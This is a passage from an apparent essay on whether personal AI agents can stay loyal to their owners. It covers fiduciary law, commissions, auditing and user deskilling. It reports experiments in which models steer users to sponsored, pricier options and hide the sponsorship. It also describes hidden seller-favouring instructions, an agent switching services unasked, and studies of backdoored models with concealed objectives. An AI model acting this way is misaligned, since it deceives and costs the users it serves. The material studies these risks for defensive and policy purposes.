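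Aguirre and colleagues would eliminate this conflict by tying revenue to whether someone uses the assistant, not to what the assistant does. The company could charge a subscription or include the cost in the price of a phone. But by Lange's standard a subscription can create another conflict, since a user who learns to deal with her landlord on her own may cancel. A subscription still seems better than commissions, since at least some people keep subscribing because the product serves them well. Aguirre and colleagues also worry that people with little money might have to settle for a less loyal assistant.

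Disclosure is a weaker remedy. Erickson would have the agent mention a conflict, perhaps at the top of its message, if a reasonable person would think the agent compromised. Aguirre and colleagues expect most such notices to be buried in terms nobody reads, or to become so common that people dismiss them. Lena would also have to judge how much a commission had distorted the advice, which she can't do without seeing the offers the twin rejected.

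Neutralising a conflict may be harder in an AI system than in a profession. A financial adviser's commission is separate from his advice, so he can at least try to ignore it. When a developer trains a model to keep people engaged, the developer's commercial interest helps form the model's judgement, and the two are hard to separate with current methods. Lange concludes that commercial assistants have a conflict of loyalty wherever retention or revenue measures shape how they treat users, and that developers must stop the conflicted activity if they can't resolve the conflict. How much those measures influence today's products is a separate factual question.

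### A breach without a loss

A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from has broken her duty even if the investment does well. Lange explains that the breach lies in the basis of her decision, because nobody can rely on conflicted judgement, even when it turns out to be right. By the same reasoning, a provider that took a fee for each lease renewal would wrong Lena even if her twin got her a fair rent.

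This strictness would help Lena in practice. She could rarely prove that a loyal twin would have got her a lower rent, and in Anthropic's trial of trading agents, people didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker one. Proving that a fee exists is much easier. But the rule also forbids fees that did no harm and might have made the twin cheaper.

The argument may not apply if Lena runs the twin at home. Lange leaves out models that people download and run or retrain themselves, because the company that made the model no longer controls it. The company can't raise the twin's engagement targets overnight or monitor Lena for signs of harm. But its earlier training choices are still in the model, and she can't inspect them any better at home. Lange doesn't settle whether the original developer, the person who runs the model or nobody would owe the duties. If Lena paid someone to maintain her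 server, that person might be the better candidate. The question matters for Gwern's proposal because he plans to build his prototype on a model of this kind.

### Auditing Lena's twin

Benthall and Shekman turn the duties into a procedure for designing or auditing a system. The designer or auditor identifies the system's context, whom it serves and what is good for them, works out how to combine their interests, and then checks whether the system is loyal and whether its designers have been careful. The order matters because nobody can check whether a system is loyal before deciding whom it should be loyal to.

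An auditor would first ask what setting the twin works in, and what rules and roles that setting has. Benthall and Shekman point out that nobody is a fiduciary for every purpose. A doctor must act in her patient's medical interests, but she has no duty to find him a flat. Lena's twin handles healthcare, housing and family matters, so the auditor would have to apply different standards to each. Professional norms could guide how the twin handles her medical records and possibly her lease, but no profession has rules for answering an estranged brother.

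The auditor would then identify the twin's principals. Lena is one. Her landlord isn't, but the twin should still be honest with him. If she shared the twin with a partner, it would have two principals, and the designer would have to decide what the twin should do when they disagreed.

Lena's behaviour doesn't settle what is good for her. Suppose moving would cost her 1,500 euros now and save her 100 euros a month for two years. If she gives future savings full weight, she gains 900 euros by moving. If each month's delay makes a euro worth 5% less to her, the savings are worth only about 1,345 euros today, so she stays. The twin can't tell from her staying whether she likes the flat or just cares more about this month than next year.

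Benthall and Shekman therefore advise against training a fiduciary system simply to copy what people do, including their bad habits. They also advise against continually updating the system's model of people's interests from its own interactions with them, because it could influence the answers it learns from. Gwern's plan to train on the owner's corrections as they arrive runs a similar risk.

They favour loyalty based on best interests over loyalty based on obedience, which brings back the problem of paternalism. One of their examples avoids most of this problem. When someone deletes an email, the provider keeps it briefly in case she deleted it by accident. Lena's twin could handle many of her instructions the same way, carrying them out but leaving her time to undo them.

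The law sometimes supplies a standard. American trustees don't have to work out each beneficiary's tastes, because the prudent investor rule requires them to invest according to modern portfolio theory. A similar rule for twins might require them to check the notice period before agreeing to any lease. Such rules are easier to audit but ignore individual differences. Benthall and Shekman note, for example, that people vary a great deal in how much privacy they want.

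Each twin has one owner, but its provider serves millions and may have to balance their interests. For example, two owners might want the same flat. The duty of impartiality forbids a fiduciary from letting self-interest or favouritism affect how it balances its beneficiaries' interests, though it needn't treat them equally. A provider would seem to breach this duty if it secretly let the higher-paying owner's twin reply first. Asking owners to rank the flats they want wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, because a theorem in voting theory shows that any rule for picking one winner from people's rankings must let one person dictate the result, allow only two outcomes, or sometimes reward people for lying about their preferences.

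The auditor would check the twin's loyalty by looking for conflicts with Lena's interests, then applying narrower rules. The twin should collect only the data it needs, share little with outsiders and avoid designs that trick her into agreeing. These rules are useful because the auditor can check them without knowing what is best for her.

The last step, care, includes the assumptions a model falls back on when it knows little about someone. Whether Lena would lend her brother money is a good example. In terms of odds,

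odds after seeing her record = odds before × P(record | she would lend) / P(record | she wouldn't)

Suppose the model starts from an assumption that 70% of people would lend to a brother, and Lena's record is only 1.1 times as likely for someone who would lend as for someone who wouldn't. Her record raises the estimate only to about 72%, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption about other people. A careful designer would choose that assumption deliberately, test it, and have the twin ask Lena when her record adds so little.

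The duty of care also limits the excuses a company can use. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media service, Zmeta, that harms its users by being addictive. Its lawyers say it took engagement as a sign of what users wanted. A court might respond that this assumption was negligent under a "prudent user" rule based on addiction research. Benthall and Shekman present the whole audit as necessary at best and never sufficient, since judges may later interpret the duties differently.

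### The objections to information fiduciaries

The law professor Jack Balkin argued more broadly in 2016 that digital companies holding people's data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties resembling those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 with *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, and their objections also apply to twins.

One objection to requiring companies to be loyal to users is that their directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. In a line Kolt quotes, Khan and Pozen write, "A fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties teeters on the edge of contradiction". Benthall and Shekman reply that directors must pursue profit within the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, disloyalty would bring fines and lost business, which would hurt shareholders too.

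This shows that directors could lawfully obey both duties, but not that they would want to. Suppose a hidden commission earns a company 30 million euros, and regulators have a 10% chance of discovering it. If the fine is the only cost, it has to exceed 300 million euros to make hiding the commission unprofitable on average. The reply therefore depends on detection and penalties, which leads to the objection about enforcement.

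A court can study one trustee's dealings with one family, but not every decision that millions of twins make. Lange proposes changes inside the company, such as independent reviews and records of why it made important decisions, so that enforcement doesn't depend on a lawsuit over each lease. Erickson adds that law firms and medical practices could also have called their duties infeasible. That comparison is only partly convincing, because a doctor doesn't change how she treats every patient with one software update. Lange's measures fit the scale better, but he admits that companies might adopt them without resolving the underlying conflict.

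Kolt suggests another way to make enforcement easier, adapted from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The law could presume that an AI agent was disloyal unless the agent could explain how its actions served the user. Lena would no longer have to prove what happened inside the twin. But a language model can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so she would want records of the offers the twin considered as well as its explanation.

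Khan and Pozen also worry that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures. A government might call companies fiduciaries and then do nothing about their size or business models. Lange says he wants fiduciary duties to complement regulation and competition policy, and he limits his claim to assistants that people use over long periods. This narrower claim is easier to defend because a twin exists to act for its owner, while a social network openly serves advertisers. But a legislature could still pass only the mildest law available, whatever Lange intends.

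### Where loyalty stops

Loyalty doesn't require a twin to break the law. Under American agency law, an agent has to follow only lawful instructions, and Riedl and Desai would build the same exception into AI agents. Some cases are still awkward. Aguirre and colleagues imagine someone rushing to hospital in a self-driving car who asks it to go five miles an hour over the speed limit. They suggest the assistant might remind the passenger of the law and let him accept responsibility, though a stricter designer would not allow this.

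A twin can also harm others without breaking any law. Aguirre and colleagues discuss AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a man who accidentally books his twentieth-anniversary dinner for the same evening as a dinner with the secretary-general, who is flying in. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues answer that a loyal assistant would share its user's concern for other people, and that designers could set a minimum weight for others' interests. They concede that an assistant that shares its user's values won't restrain a user whose values are bad.

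Kolt goes further and argues that "single-minded loyalty" to each user is the wrong goal, because many agents could serve their users well and still damage society. He wants them to promote a wider range of interests and values, but it is unclear whose values those would be. Riedl and Desai describe an agent that pays more for a record player because its training led it to prefer a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. They regard this as disloyal too, because the user loses money to a cause she didn't choose.

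The two positions are easier to reconcile if the twin states its limits openly. It could tell Lena that it won't lie to the landlord, and she could then write to him herself or find another agent. She would not have that choice if the twin quietly bargained less hard for his sake.

The hardest case is when one company runs the agents on both sides, as it might when Lena and her landlord bargain over the larger flat. Agency law forbids an agent to support the other side in his principal's transaction, but the company holds both sides' price limits and can change both agents. Kolt raises the general problem without claiming to solve it. Under Lange's rule, the company could eliminate the conflict by turning away Lena or the landlord. Otherwise it would need to keep their records separate and show that neither agent could access the other side's limit. With only a few large providers, this situation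 might be common.

### The legal position so far

Erickson wrote in 2026 that fiduciary duty "does not currently extend to conversational AI". A lawyer who uses AI still has her own duties to her clients, but a technology company doesn't become a fiduciary just by offering an assistant. A court can find a fiduciary relationship in the facts of a case, for example when someone cultivates another person's trust, claims expertise and gives advice that the other person relies on. Lange's argument is consistent with this approach, but it is philosophical, and he doesn't claim that any court has accepted it.

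Legislators have used the word "fiduciary" more readily than they have created the full duty. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 covers services that help people share their data with companies. Its preamble says these services should owe those people a fiduciary duty, and the Act bars them from using the data for other purposes. A company that managed Lena's data permissions might qualify, but the duty was not designed for an agent that negotiates her lease. India's data protection law of 2023 calls companies "data fiduciaries", though Benthall and Shekman think their role is closer to that of an ordinary data controller under European law. They also list US federal and state bills from 2021 and 2022 that proposed duties of loyalty or care for companies holding personal data.

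The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also contains rules on human oversight and on monitoring AI systems in use. These rules address problems other than disloyalty, since a person could supervise an agent closely and still miss that it secretly favors certain sellers.

Companies' own standards can even work against loyalty. In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, the platform's instructions took priority over those of the developer who built the product, and both took priority over the user's. Riedl and Desai warn that a company could use this order to favour certain sellers through instructions the user never sees. The order also has legitimate uses, such as stopping a user from switching off a safety rule. A standard for twins would need to separate instructions that limit what a twin does for its owner from instructions that make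 it serve someone else.

Riedl and Desai nevertheless think good voluntary standards could influence courts. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits, although no law required its programme. They credit that work with helping eBay win a case brought by Tiffany. A provider that kept records of its conflicts might similarly be better able to defend itself.

For Lena, ordinary consumer protection law may be the most useful place to start. Aguirre and colleagues argue that offering an AI system that appears to act for its user but secretly acts for someone else could count as a deceptive or unfair trade practice. The US Federal Trade Commission and state agencies can already pursue such practices. If a provider advertised a twin as working only for its owner but took hidden commissions, a regulator could challenge that claim without first deciding whether the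 provider was a fiduciary.

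## How the provider's interests can take over the twin

At a conference in September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's Muse agent would be free up to a generous limit and that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions". International Business Times' *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*, which quotes him, adds that merchants, not shoppers, would reportedly pay the fee. A company that earns money from sellers and controls the agent that chooses among them has a reason to influence the choice, though none of this shows that Muse favours any seller today.

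### What the fees would reward

Meta's existing apps bring in several hundred dollars a year per American user, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Subscriptions would supply part of this. To earn $300 a year per user from merchant fees alone, Meta would need each user to spend $15,000 a year through Muse at a 2% fee, or $6,000 at 5%.

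Current spending may be far below that. Engadget reports an average of $200 per purchase, but Inc. Russia gives a similar figure as the average total spent per shopper. If Inc. Russia is right, Meta needs people to buy much more through Muse, or sellers to pay much more for each sale.

The form of the fee also affects the company's incentives. In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, the two offers are $425 and $450. If every seller paid 2%, the company would earn only 50 cents more from the $450 sale. If only the more expensive seller paid a special fee of $20, the company would have a much stronger reason to prefer that seller. A flat fee on every purchase would remove the reason to favour either seller, but the company would still gain whenever the owner bought something she didn't need.

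Meta is also considering a fee when Muse saves its user money. This fits the owner's interests better, because the company earns more when it gets her a lower bill. But to calculate the fee, somebody has to decide what she would have paid otherwise. If Lena's landlord first asked for 1,600 euros a month and her twin got him down to 1,520, the company could claim to have saved her 80 euros, even if he had never expected to get 1,600.

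Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* reports that, according to Meta's executives, the information Muse collects will stay separate from the company's advertising systems. Meta also plans a version that runs on a virtual machine, and says that even Meta couldn't see the machine's contents. Instinct's founder promises users control of their data. These promises limit what data leaves the agent, but they don't stop commissions from influencing what the agent does, so a model that favours one shop would still favour it on a private virtual machine.

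### How a commission could reach Lena

Suppose Lena asks her twin to find a washing machine for under 500 euros, and the provider earns more if she buys from one particular shop.

The simplest method is a hidden instruction. Developers usually put text into the context window before the user's first message, and the user doesn't normally see it. A developer could add one line telling the model to give that shop priority. Lena would see a sensible recommendation with plausible reasons.

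The provider could also change the list of shops the twin chooses from, without changing the model itself. If the search software put the paying shop first, the twin might well choose it, since the agents in Microsoft's simulated market mostly accepted the first proposal they received. The software could also omit shops that have no agreement with the provider. The twin could then explain its choice truthfully, because it would never have seen the cheaper machine. Lena would have to search for herself to find that machine.

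*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a shopping agent can influence a purchase through the questions it asks. It tests this with simulated shoppers, so it can't show how people would react. In Lena's case, the twin might ask how soon she needs the machine but never whether noise bothers her. If the paying shop delivers fastest and sells noisy machines, her answer will lead the twin to recommend that shop, and she will feel that she made the choice herself.

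Training for engagement can make the twin serve the provider's interests without any instruction to favour a particular shop. A company could try several versions of the twin, see which one people use or buy from most, and train the model further in that direction. Lange cites research by Carroll and others showing that this gives a system an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Lena might notice only that her twin is good company and makes many suggestions, and an inspector who read its instructions would find nothing wrong.

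Advertising could be more open, with a label on each sponsored suggestion, but the twin would still have a great deal of information about what might persuade Lena. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) points out that today's targeted advertising relies on statistical guesses and rarely sways any one person. An agent with a close friend's knowledge of its user could be much more persuasive. It might remind Lena that her old machine woke her twice last week, which would make the sponsored suggestion look thoughtful.

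The provider could introduce any of these after Lena had come to rely on the twin. An update that favours a shop would look to her like one that fixes a fault, because either would make the twin choose a little differently. She could save old requests and repeat them after each update, but a few dozen would reveal only a large change in its choices.

### What models do when told about a sponsor

The most detailed experiments on this problem involve hidden instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models recommend flights for a booking company. The company earned a commission from some airlines and asked the model to prioritise them, but didn't require it. In the main test, a customer could choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting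 and type of customer. They chose the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline wouldn't distort the results.

Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In other tests, the model had the chance to advertise a study service to someone whose maths problem it could solve itself, or a payday lender to someone in financial trouble. The table shows how often four of the models promoted the sponsor.

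| Model | Dearer flight | Unneeded study service | Payday loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% | over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0–1% |

No model did best on every test, so Lena could see a good result on flights and still know little about how her twin would handle a loan. On average, the models recommended the more expensive flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the well-off customers, but the paper gives its rate for poor customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

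When a customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, many models also brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, journey times or stopovers. But models that mentioned the sponsored flight left out its price 21% of the time on average, and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, but it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

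The researchers also varied the commission and the customer's wealth to see what the models responded to. They estimated the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

P = σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*r c*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other one, *w* the customer's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A high α means the model favours sponsors whatever the sums involved, a high β means it responds to the customer's loss, and a high γ means it responds to the company's gain. Most models had a fairly high α and responded to the customer's loss, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because some already recommended the sponsor so often that they could hardly do so more. Still, the result suggests that a provider couldn't make its twin much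 fairer just by accepting smaller commissions.

When told to serve only the customer, most models recommended the sponsor less often, though many still did so sometimes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more often, frequently over 90% of the time. Schrage warns that an agent without a charter inherits whatever objective the platform optimises, but with these two models, a charter that simply told the twin to put Lena first might not have helped.

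A more specific request seems to work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request for a table, about thirty tokens long, removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them, except when the product was harmful. A table has to include facts that a sales pitch can leave out, whereas "put the customer first" leaves the model to decide what that means. Lena could ask for a table when she buys a washing machine, but it would cover only the machines the twin had found, and she couldn't ask for one when the twin shops without her.

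Sponsored agents can also influence what people choose. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes two experiments by Salvi and others with 2,012 participants. Substantially more people chose e-books randomly chosen as sponsored when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they were ordinary placements in search results. The researchers also compared how people valued keeping their book against receiving a dollar, and found no significant drop in the book's value to those the chatbot had persuaded. Perhaps the books suited them just as well, or the test was too crude to detect a small loss.

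The flight experiments tested what models do when a company tells them to favour a sponsor. They can't show whether any provider of a personal agent has done this. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Wu and colleagues instructed them only through prompts, and a company that trained its model to sell could get different results.

### Favouritism without a sponsor

A twin may favour some sellers even if nobody pays it to. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose between a real brand and nine invented ones. When all the descriptions were neutral, the models picked the real brand every time. When one invented brand's description was written to sound authoritative to an AI, the real brand's share fell to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands had such descriptions, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%. So a seller can gain an advantage by paying for better wording instead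 of a commission, though the advantage shrinks once its rivals do the same.

*The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code favoured particular companies' services, and could even switch a user's existing code to a different service without being asked. A twin might similarly move Lena's photographs to another storage company while tidying her files. Even if the twin's maker benefited, that wouldn't prove it had intended the move, because a model can pick up such habits from the text it learns from.

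*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reviews evidence that models also rate their own writing above other people's, and that models better at recognising their own writing tend to do this more. Meta now offers Muse to small businesses for building websites and talking to customers. If the bias carries over to shopping, a shopper's Muse might prefer a shop whose website Muse wrote. Nobody has tested this in Muse, but such a preference would reward businesses for becoming Meta's customers, whether or not Meta planned it.

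### Four dollars a purchase

Suppose an owner's twin makes 100 purchases a year, each time choosing between two equally good offers, one of which costs $80 more. If a commission raises how often the twin picks the more expensive offer from 50% to 55%, the owner pays an average of $4 more per purchase, or $400 more a year.

The owner would find this very hard to notice. She would end up with about 55 expensive purchases instead of 50, but chance alone often changes the number by five in either direction. Across 10 million owners, the loss would be $4 billion a year. Muse has that many accounts, but few of its users are likely to make 100 purchases, so the real total would be much smaller. Most of the money would go to the sellers rather than the provider.

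The company could detect changes in the twins' choices that are too small for any one owner to notice. If ten million twins each made 100 purchases a year, they would buy about 2.7 million things a day, so even a tiny change in their choices would show up in the company's figures almost at once. A team that tested small changes to the twin and kept the profitable ones could gradually build a biased twin without anyone deciding to cheat the owners.

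### Running the same request twice

An auditor could test for such a bias by giving the twin the same request many times, half with the commission in place and half without. Everything else would stay the same, including the owner's record, the offers and their order. If the twin chose the paying seller more often with the commission, that would be good evidence that the commission was responsible. A general tendency to choose famous brands wouldn't affect the comparison, because it would appear in both halves.

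The number of runs depends on the size of the shift. If the twin picks the paying seller with probability *p*₁ without the commission and *p*₂ with it, each half of the test needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 runs in each half, or 3,200 in total. Detecting a rise of 20 points takes only about 90 in each half, and a rise of one point takes about 39,000. At 100 purchases a year, Lena would need 32 years to collect 3,200 results. A machine can collect them much faster, but the auditor needs permission to switch the commission off, and normally only the provider can give it.

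An outsider could try something similar by changing the sellers' names. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) did this with agents that search the web, swapping the source's name while keeping the content the same. The test shows whether the twin favors one shop's name over another's, but not whether money is the reason, because the twin might favor a famous shop even if the shop paid the provider nothing. Running the test before and after a shop signed an agreement with the provider would help, though any change might also come from a model update in between.

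Even a well-run audit can miss a lot. If the provider has already trained the model to favour a seller, the results will look the same with the commission on or off. An auditor who supplies the list of offers won't see that the twin's own search leaves out cheaper shops, and one who writes the owner's requirements in advance won't notice which questions the twin fails to ask. An auditor who only counts the twin's choices will also miss flattering descriptions.

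The average can also hide a serious problem. A 5-point shift could mean that the twin favours the seller slightly with every owner, or that it shifts by 50 points with one owner in ten and not at all with the rest. Since the models in the flight tests treated rich and poor customers differently, the auditor should test different kinds of owner separately, which multiplies the number of runs. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the provider could change the model a month after passing.

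### Loyalties that someone trains in secretly

A hidden loyalty is a more serious problem than a commission. Someone who controls the training could teach the model to secretly serve a company, a government or a single person. The model might behave perfectly until a trigger appeared. For example, Lena's twin could handle her post honestly for years but play down any news that damaged its maker, or report her if she wrote to a journalist about the company.

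A secret loyalty would be harder to detect than a commission, which leaves traces in contracts and accounts. It needs no payments, so it isn't limited by what the extra sales are worth to a seller. Only a few employees may know about it, and it could affect millions of twins on the same day. An audit that compares a twin's behavior with and without a commission would not reveal it, because there would be no commission to switch off.

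Laboratory work suggests that it is technically possible for a provider to hide an objective in a twin. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed because, like a twin's owner, it could only send the model messages.

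In both experiments the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the results don't show that any provider has done it. The second experiment is somewhat encouraging, because outside inspectors with enough access found the objective. But they knew there was something to look for, and a real conspirator would try harder to hide it.

### Who should pay for the twin, and who should control it

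If only the owner pays, the provider has no commission to protect. Providers can reply that charging every owner would exclude people who can't afford a subscription. Muse's paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month, and Meta expects most people to use the free plan. This is a serious objection, but a free twin can also cost its owner money. If its bias cost her $4 a purchase, she would lose $240 after 60 purchases, which is the price of the $20 plan for a year. Someone who bought only 20 things a year would lose $80 and be better off with the free twin.

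The argument for free twins is therefore strongest for people who buy little through them, and weaker if providers exploit the people who depend most on their twins. In the flight experiments, a few models mentioned the unwanted sponsored flight more often to poorer customers. Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who defends advertising as a way to make AI accessible should consider that it makes the advice worse. Subscriptions may also become cheaper. Inc. Russia reports that Meta hopes to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient next year.

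Another option, which Lange proposes, is to keep the fees but separate the people who earn the revenue from those who design the twin. This would stop a sales manager from asking for a line in the hidden instructions. It would do less to prevent bias from training, because the design team could produce the same bias itself if it judged each new version by how much people bought. The design team would therefore also have to be kept from using sales data to judge the twin. Outsiders would find this separation hard to check.

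Wu and colleagues accept that a platform's survival often depends on its users' experience, and providers could argue that they already have enough reason to behave well because people abandon an agent that gives bad advice. But the risk of losing users protects owners only from losses they notice, and the people in Anthropic's trading trial hardly noticed theirs.

Kapoor and colleagues would give the user control of the agent. They contrast platform agents, which serve the company running them, with "agent advocates", which represent only the user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could read a shop's website for Lena and show her the products without the advertising. It could also make leaving a service easier by moving her affairs to another one.

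They think advocates will probably need open models, which anyone can download and run, because a small company that builds on a large company's closed model could lose that model whenever the large company changed its strategy. With an open model, Lena or someone she hired could read all the instructions, keep the same version for as long as she liked, and run the audit without asking permission. But an open model can still have biases from its training. In the flight experiments, the larger models in three open families were less favourable to the customer than the smaller ones. Open models have also been among the easiest for strangers to manipulate.

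Advocates need more than an independent model, because the large platforms could block them from their sites. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to prevent this, and perhaps to make the platforms provide an official way for authorised agents to connect. They also want governments to fund open models and affordable computing power. They expect platform agents to win if advocates don't get this support, because the platforms already have the users, the data and the money. They acknowledge that many people may find a platform's agent more convenient, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, and that a company that starts by building advocates may later decide to build a platform.

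The remedies work best in combination. Having the owner pay for the twin removes the main motive for bias, an open model makes bias easier to investigate, and access rules let the twin reach sellers that have no agreement with its provider. Most people won't run a server or read a model's instructions, so for them a subscription with regular outside audits seems more realistic than full independence. The auditors would need access to the training data as well as the finished twin, because testing the twin's choices can't rule out a hidden loyalty.

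Providers also have a good reason to keep some control. An agent that served only its owner might book ten restaurant tables for Saturday and cancel nine that day. Hindustan Times reports that Instinct won over some restaurant-booking companies by agreeing to prevent this. The rule limits owners and helps Instinct's business, but it also protects restaurants and other diners. An owner can judge such a rule if the provider publishes it, along with any payment it receives for enforcing it. If she ran an open model at home, she could remove both the rule and the commissions, but restaurants would then have reason to block her twin.

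## How owners come to depend on the twin

A twin that takes no commissions can still leave its owner unable to manage without it. After a few years, Lena might have forgotten how to negotiate a lease, or stopped asking herself whether she wants to stay in the flat. She might need the twin to talk to her brother. Or she might be able to do all of this herself and still keep the twin because leaving its provider would be too hard. These problems need different remedies, since Lena could probably relearn how to negotiate, but practice won't help her if the provider refuses to release her record.

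### Skills that fade without practice

When Lena negotiates her rent, she sees how the landlord reacts to her offer and perhaps does a little better next time. If the twin negotiates for her and tells her only the final rent, she doesn't learn how to negotiate.

Losing a skill to the twin needn't be a bad thing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars loses little if she has GPS. They call a lost skill disempowering only if the person needed it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. By that test, Lena can safely forget how to compare train fares, but not how to tell when her brother is in real trouble. The test doesn't cover whether the replacement will last, though. GPS is free and works with any receiver, while a single company can change or withdraw Lena's twin.

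In several experiments, people have worked with AI and then without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises one by Bastani and others, in which about 1,000 high-school students practised maths, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those students did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect within 15 minutes. In its second experiment, 585 adults solved fraction problems, and about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar that already contained the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the rest. They also skipped slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance. The first experiment found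 larger gaps, but its method of excluding weak participants probably exaggerated them.

The average hides a large difference between ways of using the AI.

| Use of the AI during practice | Solved without it | Skipped without it |
|---|---|---|
| Had no access | 77% | 7% |
| Mainly asked for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had access but reported not using it | 89% | 7% |

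These groups had done about equally well on a short test beforehand. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task. Their pay also didn't depend on their answers, and people might try harder when something of their own, such as their rent, is at stake. The result is still a discouraging sign for the use of twins, because most owners will want the task done rather than a hint about how to do it.

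The loss may be partly temporary. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged possible misinformation. When they judged items alone right after using an AI, their accuracy fell from week to week. Their accuracy at the start of each session didn't fall as much, so they seem to have recovered between sessions.

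Studies of doctors are more relevant to skills that people have built up over years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In the three months before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without the software. The researchers didn't assign the software at random, so a change in the patients or the season might explain the drop.

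*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no clear loss of skill among doctors in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The rate went from 28.3% before the period to 27.2% after it for experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% for less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a loss, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%.

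Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once people work alone again. An owner who keeps her twin running and occasionally does something herself is in the Polish doctors' position.

The people in all these studies used a chatbot or a detection program and still did some of the work. An agent can take over the whole task, which might make the loss larger. Muse and its rivals have been available only since autumn 2026, so it is too early to know how years of use would affect their owners.

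### Losing track of what one wants

People often find out what they want by having to choose. When Lena's landlord offers to renew her lease for another year, she has to decide whether she is serious about moving. If the twin predicts that she will stay and drafts an acceptance for her to approve, she may sign without making that decision.

People can also start to trust the twin's prediction about its owner over what she says about herself, which Bonagiri and colleagues call an epistemic authority shift. They imagine a worker, Maya, whose twin predicts that she prefers conciliatory language and rewrites her messages to match. Her colleagues come to see her as conciliatory, and the rewritten messages become evidence for the next version of the twin. Neither Maya nor the twin would easily detect an error in the original prediction.

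Schrage objects to the aim of matching a person's preferences as well as to the errors. He argues that even a perfect match captures her stated preferences at only one moment, so an agent that uses it to make her decisions stops her from changing. This seems too strong for groceries, but it fits the woman who is thinking of leaving her marriage. A twin trained on ten years of her emails would have plenty of information about her as a wife but little about how she is changing now.

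Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used automated tools to rate whether each conversation might distort the user's beliefs, lead her to leave value judgements to the AI, or lead her to act against her own values. In some, Claude called the user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told her what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to her.

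Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, all subjects a twin would handle. Users gave more approval than average to rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company that trained on approval could make the problem worse without meaning to. The share of rated conversations that were risky also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but perhaps only because different people were giving ratings.

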